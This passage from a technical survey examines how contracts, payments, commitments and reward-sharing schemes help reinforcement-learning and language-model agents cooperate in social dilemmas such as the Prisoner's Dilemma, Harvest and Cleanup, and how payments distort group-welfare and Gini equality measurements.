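In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a payer called the principal learns which actions to reward, so nobody has to write the conditions for payment by hand. The principal stands outside the game. In the multi-agent version, it tries to raise the agents' total reward and, as a secondary aim, to pay as little as possible. Payments are never negative, so it can't fine the agents. In each state, the agents see an offer and choose an action, without signing anything.

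Training alternates between the agent and the principal. The principal's offers stay fixed while the agent learns its best response by Q-learning. Then the agent's policy stays fixed while the principal learns which action it wants the agent to take in each state and calculates the smallest payment that makes the agent prefer that action. If the agent expects a return of 5 from its favourite action and 4.7 from the one the principal wants, the payment is 0.3. For a game of *T* steps, the paper proves that an exact version of this procedure reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most *T* + 1 rounds. The first round solves the last step of the game, the second solves the step before it, and so on back to the start.

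This largely avoids the problem that MOCA was designed to solve. An agent learns what each action is worth apart from the immediate payment, then adds the payment it expects from the current offer. It can therefore evaluate a new offer for this step without practising under it, though it still has to learn what to expect from later offers. However, the principal needs access to the agent's value estimates during training.

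The first tests used randomly generated games with one agent. Against an agent that responded perfectly, the principal earned a return within 1–2% of the best possible, although it picked the best action to encourage in only about 90% of states. Its mistakes were probably in states that were rarely reached or mattered little.

A harder test used the Coin Game on a 7 × 7 grid, with two agents and 50 steps per episode. An agent received a reward of 1 for taking a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for taking one of the other agent's colour, so taking the other agent's coin brought a small gain but could deprive the group of a larger one. Unlike the usual game, this version did not penalise an agent when the other took its coin. The principal recommended an action to each agent and aimed to set payments that made following the recommendation the agent's best choice, whatever the other agent did.

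After training the principal, the researchers replaced the agents with new ones that learned independently from scratch. The new agents' total reward was close to that of fully cooperative agents, and they followed the recommendations in roughly 80–90% of states. The payments were a little over 30% of the total reward. On average, agents earned about as much with their own policies as they would have by following the recommendations, so they had little to gain by ignoring them.

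The paper compares this with a cruder scheme that spent the same proportion on payments but gave each agent a fixed fraction of the other's reward. The cruder scheme produced much less total reward because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others. This is good evidence for targeting payments, but it doesn't show that a learned contract beats MOCA. Although the paper presents the cruder scheme as an adaptation of Christoffersen and colleagues' approach, no agent in this adaptation proposes or accepts anything, the payments come from outside, and the rule contains none of the knowledge that went into Harvest's apple threshold.

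The principal's objective also gives a unit of the agents' reward ten times the weight of a unit it pays out, so the principal will pay for improvements that a self-interested payer would not. On a smaller grid, it had to pay slightly more than the calculated minimum to get good results.

### Binding plans without payments

Agents might not need to exchange reward if they can commit to actions. Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025) object in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that changing agents' rewards may not be feasible in practice. In their model, every agent proposes an action for itself at each step, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the environment carries out the proposed actions. If any agent declines, they all choose their actions freely.

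Suppose both agents propose to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from −3 to 0. An agent that declines so it can exploit its partner also frees the partner to defect, and if both defect, each gets −2 instead of −1. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this game and the best one for both agents. It isn't the only equilibrium, because an agent loses nothing by refusing every plan if its partner always refuses too.

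To learn what to propose, an agent has to know how its proposal changes the others' willingness to commit. Zhu and colleagues' method calculates this effect by taking a gradient through the other agents' commitment policies, or through estimates of them if the agents train separately. A proposal influences the others' decisions in the same step, whereas Yang and colleagues' payers influence what another agent does after its next learning update.

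Zhu and colleagues report that their committing agents earn higher returns and learn faster than independent learners, agents with contractual reward transfers and agents with a mediator. However, the committing agents also learn differently from the contracting agents. They model one another's decisions, while the contracting agents treat one another as part of the environment. The advantage may therefore come from the learning method, which might also benefit contracts with payments. Like Hughes and colleagues' contracts on actions, the plans these agents commit to can't compensate an agent that would lose by accepting, such as a car in Emergency Merge.

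### Agents that read the contract

A language model can often work out what a contract is worth by reading it. In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) built social dilemmas in the video game Minecraft for agents based on Voyager, a language-model system that plays it. The agents negotiated contracts in ordinary language, and the framework included a mechanism for judging them. In one negotiation, an agent accepted an offer that would leave it with 37 emeralds and the proposer, Glitch, with 41, reasoning that Glitch deserved more for the extra work of mining diamonds.

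A MOCA agent would need many episodes to estimate those two totals. The agent in Minecraft could compare them before signing. It also judged whether the division was fair, which the theorem doesn't consider in explaining when agents accept contracts. One transcript can't show how often such reasoning leads to good contracts. Yocum and colleagues say their preliminary experiments provide evidence that contracts improve outcomes.

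*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which six language models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player Public Goods game, the Trust Game and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The prompts explained the rules and told each model to maximize its own points. None of the models was trained on the payoffs, so any response to a payment came from reading the terms.

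The study compared contracts with three other mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** players change partners and see a record of what their new partner did before.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party choose for them, according to a published plan that depends on who else has delegated.

For contracts, each player proposed a set of payments and the players voted on the proposals. The winning contract took effect only if every player then accepted it. Tewolde and colleagues tested every combination of models three times, except in the reputation experiments, where players had to keep changing partners. The tests involved more than 50,000 decisions in total. In the table, 0 is the average payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

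| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection for high scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the history of past partners | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which the models don't learn, but users gradually switch to the ones that score best. The high scores mean that models which cooperate well under a mechanism also earn more under it, so they displace the others.

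Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the mechanisms can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, although repetition and the fuller version of reputation require that play be likely enough to continue. The differences in the middle column must therefore come from how the models handle each mechanism. Contracts did better than mediation mainly because two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it was in their interest. This advantage disappeared once selection had reduced the share of weaker models.

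Most of the proposed contracts were sound. They made cooperation weakly dominant (never worse for a player than defecting, and sometimes better) 94% of the time in Public Goods and 81% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Trust Game was harder, perhaps because its players have different roles and the second can gain 10 by keeping the proceeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a suitable contract for it 83% of the time, and the other models did so between 50% and 67% of the time. Players could vote down bad proposals, so one good contract was often enough for the whole group.

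The gains from contracts were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in these games. Contracts were the only mechanism that failed to get GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B to cooperate in a Stag Hunt, which suggests that weaker models have trouble reasoning about them. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

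The models had one large advantage over MOCA's agents. The prompt gave them the payoffs of a single-move game, so they could calculate how large a fine had to be. In Harvest, an agent would first have to discover which acts do the damage. Tewolde and colleagues leave such longer games to future work, so their benchmark doesn't test whether a language model could write the rules that MOCA's designers supplied by hand.

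## How much of its reward must an agent share before cooperation pays?

MOCA needed a payment rule designed for each game. Reward shares need no such rule, because an agent that receives part of another agent's return gains from anything that raises that return. The agents only have to settle the size of the shares.

### The one-third threshold

Suppose two agents each keep a fraction *s* of their own reward and give the rest to the other. Agent 1 then learns from

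$$r_1' = s\,r_1 + (1-s)\,r_2$$

The table shows one agent's altered reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from −3 to 0.

| | Any *s* | *s* = 0.8 | *s* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Agent cooperates alone | −3*s* | −2.4 | −1.8 |
| Agent defects alone | −3(1 − *s*) | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Both defect | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Each agent must give away more than a third of its reward for cooperation to be dominant. Whatever its partner does, an agent that defects gains 1 and reduces its partner's reward by 2. If each agent keeps a share *s* of its own reward and gives the rest to its partner, a defector keeps *s* of the gain and bears 1 − *s* of the loss. Cooperation is therefore dominant when *s* < 2(1 − *s*), which means *s* < 2/3. For example, cooperation is dominant if the agents keep 60%, but defection is still dominant if they keep 80%. At *s* = 1/2, the payoffs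 are exactly those of the contract with a fine of 1.5, but sharing rewards doesn't require anyone to define defection.

In a group of *n* agents that divide their gifts equally, each of the others receives a fraction (1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1). If an agent gains *g* by defecting and costs the others *H* in total, cooperation pays when

$$\frac{s}{(1-s)/(n-1)} < \frac{H}{g}$$

The left side is how many times more an agent values a unit of its own reward than a unit of a neighbour's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the right side is 2.

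Agents need not divide their rewards equally. In a sharing matrix, the entry $t_{ij}$ is the fraction of agent *i*'s reward that goes to agent *j*, and $t_{ii}$ is the fraction it keeps. Agent *j* then learns from

$$r_j' = \sum_i t_{ij}\, r_i \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_j t_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every } i$$

Each row adds up to 1, so any reward one agent receives through a transfer comes from another agent, and the total doesn't change. The columns need not add up to 1, so one agent may own more of the group's reward than another.

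### How much can each agent keep?

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) use the threshold to measure how hard a dilemma is. They count a dilemma as resolved only if cooperation is dominant, so that no agent has to guess what the others will do. The symmetrical self-interest level is the largest fraction of their own rewards that agents can keep, if they share the rest equally, with cooperation still dominant. It is never below 1/*n*, because when every agent keeps 1/*n*, each receives an equal share of the group's total and wants that total to be as high as possible. In their own two-player examples, which have slightly different payoffs, the level is 3/4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2/3 in both Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

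The measure doesn't change if every payoff is multiplied by ten or has the same amount added to it. A MATE token has to be made larger as payoffs grow, whereas the amount transferred under a fixed share grows automatically.

For unequal sharing, Willis and colleagues look for the matrix in which the agent that keeps the least keeps as much as possible. They call that fraction the general self-interest level and compute it with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints:

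$$\max z \quad \text{subject to} \quad t_{ii} \geq z, \quad t_{ij} \geq 0, \quad \sum_j t_{ij} = 1,$$

$$\sum_j t_{ji}\left[r_j(D, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) - r_j(C, \mathbf{a}_{-i})\right] \leq 0$$

Under the last condition, agent *i* must not gain by defecting (*D*) instead of cooperating (*C*), once it owns its shares of everyone's reward. This must hold for each agent and each combination $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ of the others' actions, which makes $n2^{n-1}$ conditions. With 17 players there are over a million, and a laptop took 86 seconds. The time roughly tripled with each extra player.

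To see what happens in larger groups, Willis and colleagues linked players in pairs that each play a Prisoner's Dilemma, with every player using one action against all its partners. With the payoffs used here, their formulas give these limits on what an agent can keep:

| Who affects whom | Equal shares | Best matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone affects everyone equally | 2/(*n* + 1) | 2/(*n* + 1) |
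| Each player affects only one other, in a ring | 2/(*n* + 1) | 2/3 |
| Everyone affects everyone, but half as much with each step around a circle | 2/(*n* + 1) | Falls towards 1/3 |
| One "tycoon" plays with everybody, and the others play only with the tycoon | 2/(*n* + 1) | 2/(*n* + 1) |

In the first group, each of ten players can keep only 2/11 of its reward and must give away the other 82%. Cooperation is as valuable as before, but its benefit is spread over nine players, each with little to offer in return. In the ring, a player needs to give a third of its reward to the one player whose action affects it, however many others there are. Sharing equally would send most of the transferred reward to players with no influence. The tycoon has to motivate every other player from its own reward alone.

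So the size of a group matters less than how many of its members depend on any one agent. That is encouraging for large systems where agents mostly affect their neighbours. But calculating how much reward an agent must share requires the full payoff table, which nobody has for a game like Harvest.

### Why would an agent agree to share?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agreement to share raises each agent's reward from −2 to −1, just as a contract on actions does. The agreement has to be binding. Willis and colleagues suggest using legal contracts, self-executing contracts on a blockchain, or programs that can read one another's code before acting for their owners.

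The case for signing is weaker in Chicken. In their version, a player gets 3 if both back down and 4 if it dares while the other backs down. A player that expects the other to back down anyway has no reason to sign an agreement that leaves it with 3. (Agents may also hold back when several of them can make binding offers, even in games where an agreement would help them all.)

Players with unequal rewards may also disagree about how to divide them. Willis and colleagues take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives 3 each and triple one player's rewards, so that cooperation gives 9 and 3. Neither player can keep more than half of its own reward, because it would then prefer to defect. The richer player needs to give its partner only 1/18 of its reward to make cooperation worthwhile for the partner, but it must also give up another 8/18. If the partner gets that too, both end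 up with 6, and the richer player might reasonably object. Willis and colleagues suggest giving the excess to a third party, the "lawyer", who passes it on only to players who cooperated. This could leave the players with 8 and 4. But the lawyer would have to know who cooperated, and one attraction of sharing returns was that nobody needed to know this.

### The threshold in Harvest and Cleanup

Researchers can estimate the threshold by training agents when they have no payoff table. Willis and colleagues (2025) first trained seven agents on their own rewards alone, then lowered the fraction of its reward each agent kept in steps and continued training. They started from selfish policies because if even these agents turned to cooperation, it was probably the only stable outcome. The threshold is the largest fraction kept at which the total reward was not statistically worse than the best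 they measured. The table gives the average total reward over five runs.

| Fraction kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

This puts the threshold between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. The agents had to give away around 70% of their reward before cooperating was worthwhile, which makes these games seem like far harder dilemmas than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

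Most of the difference comes from the number of agents. An agent that keeps 0.29 of its reward gives about 12% to each of six others, so it values its own apple 2.5 times as much as a neighbour's. By the inequality above, the estimates suggest that selfish behaviour reduces the other agents' reward by 2.5 to 3 times what the selfish agent gains in Commons Harvest, and by 2 to 2.5 times in Clean Up. The ratio in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 2. This interpretation is rough because learning difficulties also affect the estimates.

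In one recording from Clean Up, before agents shared rewards, three of them cleaned at the start of an episode and left for the orchard once apples appeared. After training with sharing, one of the three cleaned full-time and received reward only from the apples others picked. If six pickers each collect *R* apples and everyone keeps a quarter of their reward and splits the rest equally among the other agents, the cleaner gets 0.75*R* and each picker gets 0.875*R*, so the two roles receive similar rewards.

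The threshold depends partly on what the agents learned beforehand. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had only played alone, the agents learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more of their reward than the estimated limit, though more slowly. In Commons Harvest, the agents still had trouble coordinating after sharing had removed their conflict of interest. Seven sharing agents together collected less than one agent by itself. By the end they shared so evenly that all of them would have been better off if six had stayed in an empty corner while the seventh picked.

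### A market in shares

The researchers set the shares in these experiments. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023), two self-interested agents decided the shares themselves. They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here.

When the experimenters split all rewards equally, both agents learned to cooperate. When the agents could choose at each step whether to split rewards, and a split required both to agree, they learned to refuse and defect. Each agent chose its move and whether to share at the same time, so it could refuse the split and defect against a partner that was willing to share and cooperate, which earned it 0.

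Trading worked better. Each agent began with all of its own shares, and at every step it could offer to swap some for the same number of its partner's. A swap took place only if both agents wanted it. With swaps of 50%, the agents first drifted into mutual defection, then reached stable cooperation after rather long training.

The difference probably arose because a completed trade was a commitment. An agent that regretted a trade could get its shares back only if its partner agreed, whereas in the earlier version either agent could withdraw at every step.

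With swaps of 10%, each agent ended up with about 40% of its own shares and 60% of the other's, so it had traded away well over the one third that theory requires. When both agents cooperate, the transfers cancel and oversharing doesn't reduce either one's reward, so the agents had no incentive to return to the minimum.

Kölle and colleagues also tried a small two-agent version of Cleanup. Before each episode, each agent named the fraction of its reward it wanted to keep, and the higher number applied to both, so either could block sharing by naming 100%. The agents divided the work into cleaning and picking and did much better than agents without shares, but it is unclear whether the result was stable. All shares traded at the same price, which is easier to justify when the agents are identical than when one is productive and the other idle. Kölle and colleagues propose a broker that sets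 prices.

### Learning the whole matrix

In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020), each agent learns its own row of the sharing matrix and so decides who gets its reward. Agents start by keeping 99% of their reward. The method aims to reduce the price of anarchy, which is the total loss in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this ratio is 4/2 = 2, and with enough sharing it falls to 1.

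Agents can't compute the price of anarchy in a large game, so Gemp and colleagues derived an upper bound on a local version of it that each agent can estimate as it learns. Under the resulting rule, an agent tries a small random change to its row for several training steps. If its loss, including its shares of the others' losses, has grown, it moves the row the opposite way. Otherwise it leaves the row alone.

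In a simulated road network, four drivers each took 65 minutes until a new shortcut opened, all of them used it, and the time rose to 80. Drivers using D3C got close to the best possible average. In five-agent Cleanup, D3C raised both the total and individual rewards above those of selfish learners, and the agents took turns cleaning. When agents were trained directly on the total reward, two of them always became permanent cleaners and ate nothing. D3C also led to alliances. In a model election with two candidates in each of two rival parties, every candidate ended up with about 46% of its own stake, 46% of its party colleague's and 4% of each opponent's.

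Each agent controls only its own row, but it is not purely self-interested, because it follows a rule that the designers derived from a goal for the group. Gemp and colleagues also tried a selfish rule, in which an agent adjusts its row to reduce its own original loss. This worked in a Prisoner's Dilemma with two players but failed with three, five and ten. It is only one experiment with one learning rule, but it suggests that selfish agents may not find good shares by themselves in larger groups.

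D3C also lets an agent give away a share of its reward without the recipient's consent, which passes on a loss when the reward is negative. Suppose one agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma assigns 40% of its reward to a partner that assigns nothing in return. Both still defect, and the first agent ends up with −1.2 while its partner gets −2.8. Gemp and colleagues call this stealing and note that the victim can't opt out. They also tried the reverse scheme, where agents volunteer to take on other agents' losses, but made no significant progress on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

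### Sharing with neighbours

The ring of players suggested that agents need to share only with those who affect them. *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) builds this into a method called LToS, which gives each agent two policies. The upper policy decides at every step how to divide the agent's reward between itself and its neighbours, and the lower one chooses actions that maximise what the agent receives after sharing. The upper policy learns to increase the total reward of all agents rather than its own, so LToS suits a city that owns all its traffic lights better than it suits competing firms.

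Shares that changed with the situation, as in LToS, did better than fixed ones. In the game Jungle, 20 agents could eat food for a reward of 1 or attack each other, which gave the attacker 2 and the victim −4. Average reward per step was 0.66 without sharing, 0.71 with fixed shares and 0.86 with LToS. The estimated maximum was 0.95. On a simulated grid of 36 traffic lights, vehicles waited for an average of 0.78 red lights per intersection without sharing, 0.80 with fixed shares and 0.58 with LToS. Most lights kept less of their own reward during the two rush periods, and the least during the heavier one.

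In a two-agent corridor version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Yi and colleagues observed that one agent at first gave the other its entire reward, after which neither had a reason to defect. A self-interested agent would want something in return, but their method, LToS, works without compensating the giver.

### Where shares fall short

Sharing rewards can't make an action attractive if the action lowers the agent's own reward and raises nobody else's. In Wang and colleagues' medium-risk Stag Hunt, an agent that switches from foraging to hunting while its partner forages reduces its own reward from 1 to −6, and its partner gains nothing. Foraging together therefore remains an equilibrium however the agents divide their rewards. A contract that makes a lone forager compensate a lone hunter removes that equilibrium, because a contract can treat the two agents' actions differently.

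Large stakes in other agents' returns can also weaken an agent's reason to work. If the shared reward includes all costs, any action that benefited the agent before sharing still does, but by less. But suppose an agent keeps 29% of each apple it picks, an apple is worth 1, picking one uses energy worth 0.4, and the agreement covers apples but not energy. The agent would do better to pick nothing and take its share of its neighbours' apples, although the group loses a net 0.6 for each apple it leaves unpicked.

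Learning agents that share most of their reward may become idle even without hidden costs, because most of what they receive depends on what others did. Willis and colleagues got their best results in both Commons Harvest and Clean Up when agents kept the threshold fraction of their reward, not when all seven shared equally. They think keeping more of their own reward made it easier for agents to learn which of their actions earned it, though they didn't measure idleness directly. In a third game, where agents eat mushrooms that reward either the eater or the whole group, sharing slightly lowered the total reward. Eating the mushrooms that reward the group turned out to be in each agent's own long-term interest, so there was no dilemma to resolve, and sharing probably only made that interest harder to learn.

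Finally, sharing requires someone to observe each agent's returns. D3C agents broadcast every reward to the whole group, and all these methods assume that a unit of reward is worth the same to everyone. An apple count may be easier to check than whether an agent picked too greedily, but sharing gives agents a new reason to hide apples, because an agent that keeps 29% of its reward gains more than three times as much from a hidden apple as from a reported one.

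## How should payments be counted when group welfare is measured?

Sharing reward leaves a group's total reward unchanged, but some gifts and incentives increase it. A study that adds up everything its agents received may therefore report an improvement even if the agents have become worse at the task.

### The welfare identity

Let *P* be the total that recipients receive in transfers and *C* the total that payers lose. Adding up the altered rewards $r_i'$ of all agents gives

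$$\sum_i r_i' = \sum_i r_i + (P - C)$$

The first sum on the right is environmental welfare, and *P* − *C* is the unfunded part of the payments. If payers bear the full cost, *P* equals *C*, and the sum of altered rewards equals environmental welfare however much the agents pay each other. If payers bear only a fraction α of what they give, the sum of altered rewards exceeds environmental welfare by (1 − α)*P*.

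A rise in total altered reward can therefore come from better play or from larger unfunded payments. If a group picks 20 fewer apples but its members give each other 30 units of unfunded reward, the total rises by 10.

Adding up altered rewards can also make a group's play look worse than it was. In the chip game with breakable contracts, for example, an agent that broke a promise lost 1 unit, and no other agent received it.

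### One round of the Prisoner's Dilemma

The ledger below covers a single round between agents A and B, with A's reward first.

| Payment | What the agents do | Environment rewards | Altered rewards | Environmental welfare | Sum of altered rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | −4 | −4 |
| Funded gift: A gives B 1 | Both defect | −2, −2 | −3, −1 | −4 | −4 |
| Unfunded incentive: A gives B 1.5 for cooperating | A defects, B cooperates | 0, −3 | 0, −1.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
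| Unfunded incentives: each gives the other 3 | Both defect | −2, −2 | 1, 1 | −4 | 2 |
| Contract with a fine of 1.5 | Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −2 | −2 |

The contract ranks first by environmental welfare but third by the sum of altered rewards, behind a round in which one agent exploits the other and a round in which both defect.

The Harvest agents that exchanged large MATE tokens instead of picking apples did something close to paying a partner 3 to defect.

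Agents transfer no reward under the contract, so the amount they pay each other is a poor measure of how much the payments matter. Du and colleagues list the frequency of gifts and the size of incentives among the metrics researchers use for such methods. These metrics help explain what the agents are doing, but they don't measure cooperation.

### What the main studies count

Lupu and Precup define an agent's return as its environment rewards plus its gifts. Under their zero-sum rule, gifts do not change the group's total return, because each one is also a loss to the giver. Under the fixed-budget rule, gifts can raise the total. Ten agents with 40 units each can add 400 units to an episode, or 40 per agent on average, even if they pick no apples. That average is a third of the 0-to-120 scale on the study's chart of average return. The actual addition is smaller, because an agent uses up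 its budget even when its gifting beam reaches nobody.

Under the replenishable budget, which grows by 1 for every 2 apples picked, gifts can raise the reported return by at most half, so an average of 60 apples could appear as a return of 90.

The main result holds even though the returns include gifts, because gifts can only raise the measured returns of agents with budgets, and those agents did worse anyway. The sustainability score (the average time step at which agents collect apples) excludes gifts and shows the same collapse. By the end of training, agents rarely gave anything, so the final returns contain few gifts.

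The early returns are less reliable. The reported returns of all four groups were similar in the first thousand episodes, but some of the return in the groups with budgets may have been gifts. Untrained agents choose many actions at random, and an agent that gives once every 25 steps spends all 40 units in a 1,000-step episode. Lupu and Precup warn that a large enough budget could draw agents away from the task.

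**Learned incentives.** When LIO trains an agent's incentive function, it counts only α times what the agent pays as a cost. Yang and colleagues set α to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to 0.0001 in Cleanup, where the largest possible payment of 2 therefore counts as a cost of 0.0002. In the Escape Room they set α to 1, but applied the cost through a separate optimiser with a tenth of the learning rate.

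If the reported returns included these payments, they would be badly inflated. One payer in Cleanup could add up to 100 units to a 50-step episode. The numbers in the paper indicate that they don't include them:

- Yang and colleagues give the best possible joint return in the two-player Escape Room as 9. An incentive of just over 1, added for the recipient and not subtracted from the payer, would bring the total above 10.
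- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a LIO agent that defected against a cooperating partner had a joint reward near −3, which is the environmental welfare of that outcome. The partner needed more than 1 unit to learn to cooperate, and with α at 0 nothing pushed the incentive back down. Counting it would have put the total above −2.
- In Cleanup, the paper describes the results as extrinsic rewards, its term for environment rewards.

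A joint return of 9 in the Escape Room would also fit a calculation that adds each payment to the recipient's reward and subtracts it in full from the payer's. One appendix calculates total reward this way for its plots. The payments cancel in the total, so both methods give environmental welfare.

In the one-sided Escape Room, the recipient's reward curve includes the incentives it received, while the paper describes the payer's curve in terms of environment reward. Adding the two agents' individual returns may therefore give more than the reported joint return.

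Transfers cancel out under the contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues, so the agents' total reward after transfers equals the total they receive from the environment. The gifts in their comparison also come out of the giver's own reward, so the way the study counts payments can't explain the advantage of contracts over gifts.

| Study | How much the payer loses | Difference between the reported total and environmental welfare |
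|---|---|---|
| Lupu and Precup, zero-sum gifts | All of it | None |
| Lupu and Precup, fixed budget | Nothing | Up to 40 per agent |
| Lupu and Precup, replenishable budget | Nothing | Up to half of the apples picked |
| Yang and colleagues, learned incentives | Nothing from its policy's reward | Apparently none |
| Christoffersen and colleagues, contracts | All of it | None |

### Who gets the total?

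Even a correct total does not show how unequal the result is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the total under a contract is −2 whether the agents split the gain or the proposer takes all of it.

A high total can also depend on inequality. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained agents in Cleanup to maximise the group's reward. It found no solution, in any setting tested, with a collective return above 20 in which every agent earned any reward.

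Most studies therefore report an equality score as well. The usual formula comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), which argues that no single number can describe a group with mixed motives. For *N* agents with returns $R_i$, the score is

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}$$

The fraction is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If all returns are equal, *E* is 1. If one agent gets everything, *E* is 1/*N*, so if no return is negative, the lowest score is 0.5 for two agents and 0.1 for ten. The formula assumes that returns aren't negative, but they often are when agents can pay each other or when acting reduces their reward.

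| Returns | Situation | Equality score |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −2 | Both defect | 1 |
| −3, −1 | Both defect, and one gives the other 1 | 1.25 |
| 0, −3 | One defects against a cooperator | 1.5 |
| 3, 0 | The same, with 3 added to every payoff | 0.5 |
| 10, −1 | Escape Room without payment | 0.39 |
| 6, 3 | Escape Room with a payment of 4 to the agent at the lever | 0.83 |

When the equality score's denominator is negative, the formula adds inequality to the score instead of subtracting it. For example, two agents with −2 each are perfectly equal and score 1, but a gift that makes them unequal raises the score to 1.25. The score also depends on where zero is set. Adding 3 to every payoff doesn't change which action is better, but it lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5 when only one agent defects.

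The score is most extreme when gains and losses nearly cancel. For example, returns of 5.1 and −5 give a score of −49.5, while returns of 5 and −5.1 give 51.5.

Lupu and Precup found very low equality early in training among agents with zero-sum gifts. They explain that these agents gave away more than they gathered. This left some with negative returns, so the low equality scores can't be read on the usual scale. The effect disappeared as the agents learned to pick apples and stopped giving.

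*Beware the Gini Index!* (2021) notes that the index doesn't apply when the average is zero and can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when some values are negative. *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values* (De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi, 2019) reports that common practice is to replace negative values or leave them out. That would be a poor choice for a social dilemma, where an agent with a negative return may be the one that did the unpaid work. In the Escape Room, for example, leaving out negative values would exclude the agent at the lever.

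Changing the denominator can help. Dividing by the absolute value of the total works if every agent has a loss, but not if some gain and others lose. Raffinetti, Siletti and Vernizzi (2015), in *On the Gini coefficient normalization when attributes with negative values are considered*, propose a different denominator that keeps the coefficient between 0 and 1. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) adds a small positive number to the average return in the denominator. This prevents division by zero when every agent's return is zero, but it wouldn't fix the scores in the table. With only a few agents, reporting every agent's return is simpler.

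*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses a second, separate score for how evenly agents contribute labour to the public good, with 0 meaning that one agent does everything. Where agents can pay each other, a low labour score is not necessarily a bad sign, because one agent may be doing all the cleaning for a fair wage. The score would also be low if that agent were unpaid, so a reader needs the returns as altered by payments to distinguish the two cases.

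### Costs outside the final score

Most studies report how well agents do at the end of training, which leaves out the reward they gave up earlier. Payments deducted from the payer's own reward cancel out in the group's total, but an agent that pays early in training may never recover what it gave. The group can also lose environment reward while its agents try out bad payments.

In theory, these losses can disappear from the calculation. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) uses a player's average payoff as the number of rounds goes to infinity. A player that pays out 500 units while its partner learns has lowered its average by 0.5 after 1,000 rounds, but by only 0.0005 after a million. This measure is reasonable for advertising auctions that run thousands of times an hour, but less so for agents that meet a few hundred times.

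These losses are also easier to see with some training methods than with others. Christoffersen and colleagues leave MOCA out of their learning curves because its agents spend most of training under random contracts, so their rewards aren't comparable with those of other agents. MOCA's final scores are comparable, but they don't measure how much an agent would lose by learning this way in a real market.

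Enforcement has a cost too, even if nobody breaks a contract. The contract in the ledger improves environmental welfare by 2 per round. If checking the agents' actions cost more than 2 per round, the agents would do better as a group by defecting without a contract. None of the simulations discussed so far includes this cost.

If each transfer carries a fee, group welfare depends on how much reward is transferred. Suppose seven agents in Clean Up each keep a quarter of their reward and transfer the other three quarters to one another. A 5% fee on transfers would take 3.75% of the group's total reward. A fine that no agent triggers would incur no fee. Partly because transferring reward may be costly, Willis and colleagues look for the smallest transfers that resolve a dilemma.

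A welfare sum also misses the losses of anyone it leaves out. When two players in the chip game formed an alliance, their combined share of the prize rose from 2/3 to 1, while the total for all three players stayed at 1. Kolumbus and colleagues show that bidders in an auction can gain in a similar way at the auctioneer's expense, and a study that counts only the bidders would report higher welfare.

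Whether a payment counts as funded also depends on whose rewards are summed. In the Coin Game with an outside principal, the payments add new reward if the sum covers only the agents, but they cancel out if it also includes the principal.

### Is one agent's reward worth as much as another's?

Adding up agents' rewards assumes that a unit of reward means the same for every agent. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this. If a designer multiplies all of one agent's rewards by ten, the agent's best policy stays the same, but that agent's rewards count ten times as much in the group's total.

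In Emergency Merge, whether a manoeuvre raises group welfare can depend on how the designers weight delay. They penalise each step of delay 100 times as heavily for the ambulance as for a car. Suppose that letting the ambulance through saves it 20 steps and delays seven cars by 5 steps each. With the designers' weights, the group gains 2,000 and loses 35. If every vehicle's delay counted equally, the group would gain 20 and lose 35, so its welfare would fall. The designers had good reason to value an ambulance's time more highly, but the agents did not discover that value for themselves.

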